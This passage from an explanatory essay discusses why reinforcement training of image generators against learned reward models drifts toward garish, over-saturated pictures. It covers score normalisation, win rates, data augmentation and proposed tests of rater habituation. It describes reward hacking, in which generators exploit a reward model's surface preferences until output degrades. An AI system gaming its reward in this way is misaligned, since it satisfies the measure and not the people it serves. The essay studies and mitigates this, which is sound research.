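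*Pref-GRPO* proposes that the collapse comes from how the training method rescales scores. For each prompt, the method generates a group of pictures, subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, their rescaled scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. A trivial difference, perhaps due to slightly stronger colour, therefore affects training as much as a large one.

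The researchers replaced the scores with win rates, the share of comparisons that each picture won against others in its group. The pictures no longer deteriorated during long training, even when the win rates came from the original scores. Tiny gaps between scores can't fully explain the earlier deterioration if the method rescales win rates in the same way, since ranking four similar pictures also spreads them out. The result still bears on the earlier prediction that people who see two things side by side favour the more striking one. Here a computer made the comparisons, and they led to less garish pictures.

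Developers can also limit the damage by stopping training before the collapse, though *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this leaves the cause in place. Ban and colleagues changed the reward model itself. While training it on votes from Arena's leaderboard, they randomly altered the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, so that the model would depend less on such surface features.

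If the alterations are large enough, the reward model can't learn that vivid pictures win, because the colours in its training images no longer match those that voters saw. Its scores are then unlikely to push a generator towards garish colour. But the model also can't learn which level of saturation people like best, so the method removes that peak from the reward along with the error. Complexity, subject and composition can still affect the score, so escalation in those would still be possible.

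### Fresh votes and bored voters

Martindale's prediction depends on raters tiring of what they have seen, which none of these studies measures. A direct test would follow the same people over several rounds of voting and retraining, and check whether they came to prefer more stimulating output than newcomers do. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of feedback, but they used a fixed reward model as the judge, and its scoring doesn't change with repeated exposure.

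DarwinTunes comes closest to testing habituation, because people kept rating new music for more than 2,500 generations. If listeners had habituated strongly, rhythms should have kept getting more complex, but they stopped doing so after about 600 generations. Poor copying could have hidden the pressure toward complexity, however, since it also held back improvements that listeners wanted. Most listeners probably had little chance to get bored, because on average each gave about 12 ratings, or less than two minutes of music. Armand Leroi, one of the experiment's leaders, heard far more and told Scientific American that the loops were danceable but not something to listen to all night.

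A much smaller experiment, reported in *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance*, did use one panel repeatedly. In each of four rounds, 13 volunteers listened to five versions of a piece of music, each with more random changes than the last, and voted for their favourite, which became the starting point for the next round. If the volunteers had grown bored, they might have chosen more heavily altered versions in later rounds. But the researchers designed the experiment to study inheritance, and 13 people voting four times could reveal such a shift only if it was very large.

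Arena's votes would allow a better test. Ban and colleagues trained one reward model on 5 million of these votes, cast over almost 14 months. This is the pooled case from the earlier predictions. If voters had come to want more vivid or intricate pictures during that time, the model would have learned an average of their old and new tastes.

Researchers could instead train one reward model on the early votes and another on the late ones, leaving the colours of the training pictures unaltered, and then have both score the same pictures at several levels of saturation and detail. If the late model's scores peaked at higher saturation or detail, that would be a sign of escalating taste. The peak could also have moved because different people were voting, or because newer generators had made better vivid pictures. Comparing regular voters with first-time voters in the same month would help identify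 the cause. If only the regulars' peak had moved, boredom from voting would be the likely reason. If the newcomers' peak had moved as far, they might have tired of generated pictures elsewhere, or taste might have changed for reasons unrelated to boredom.
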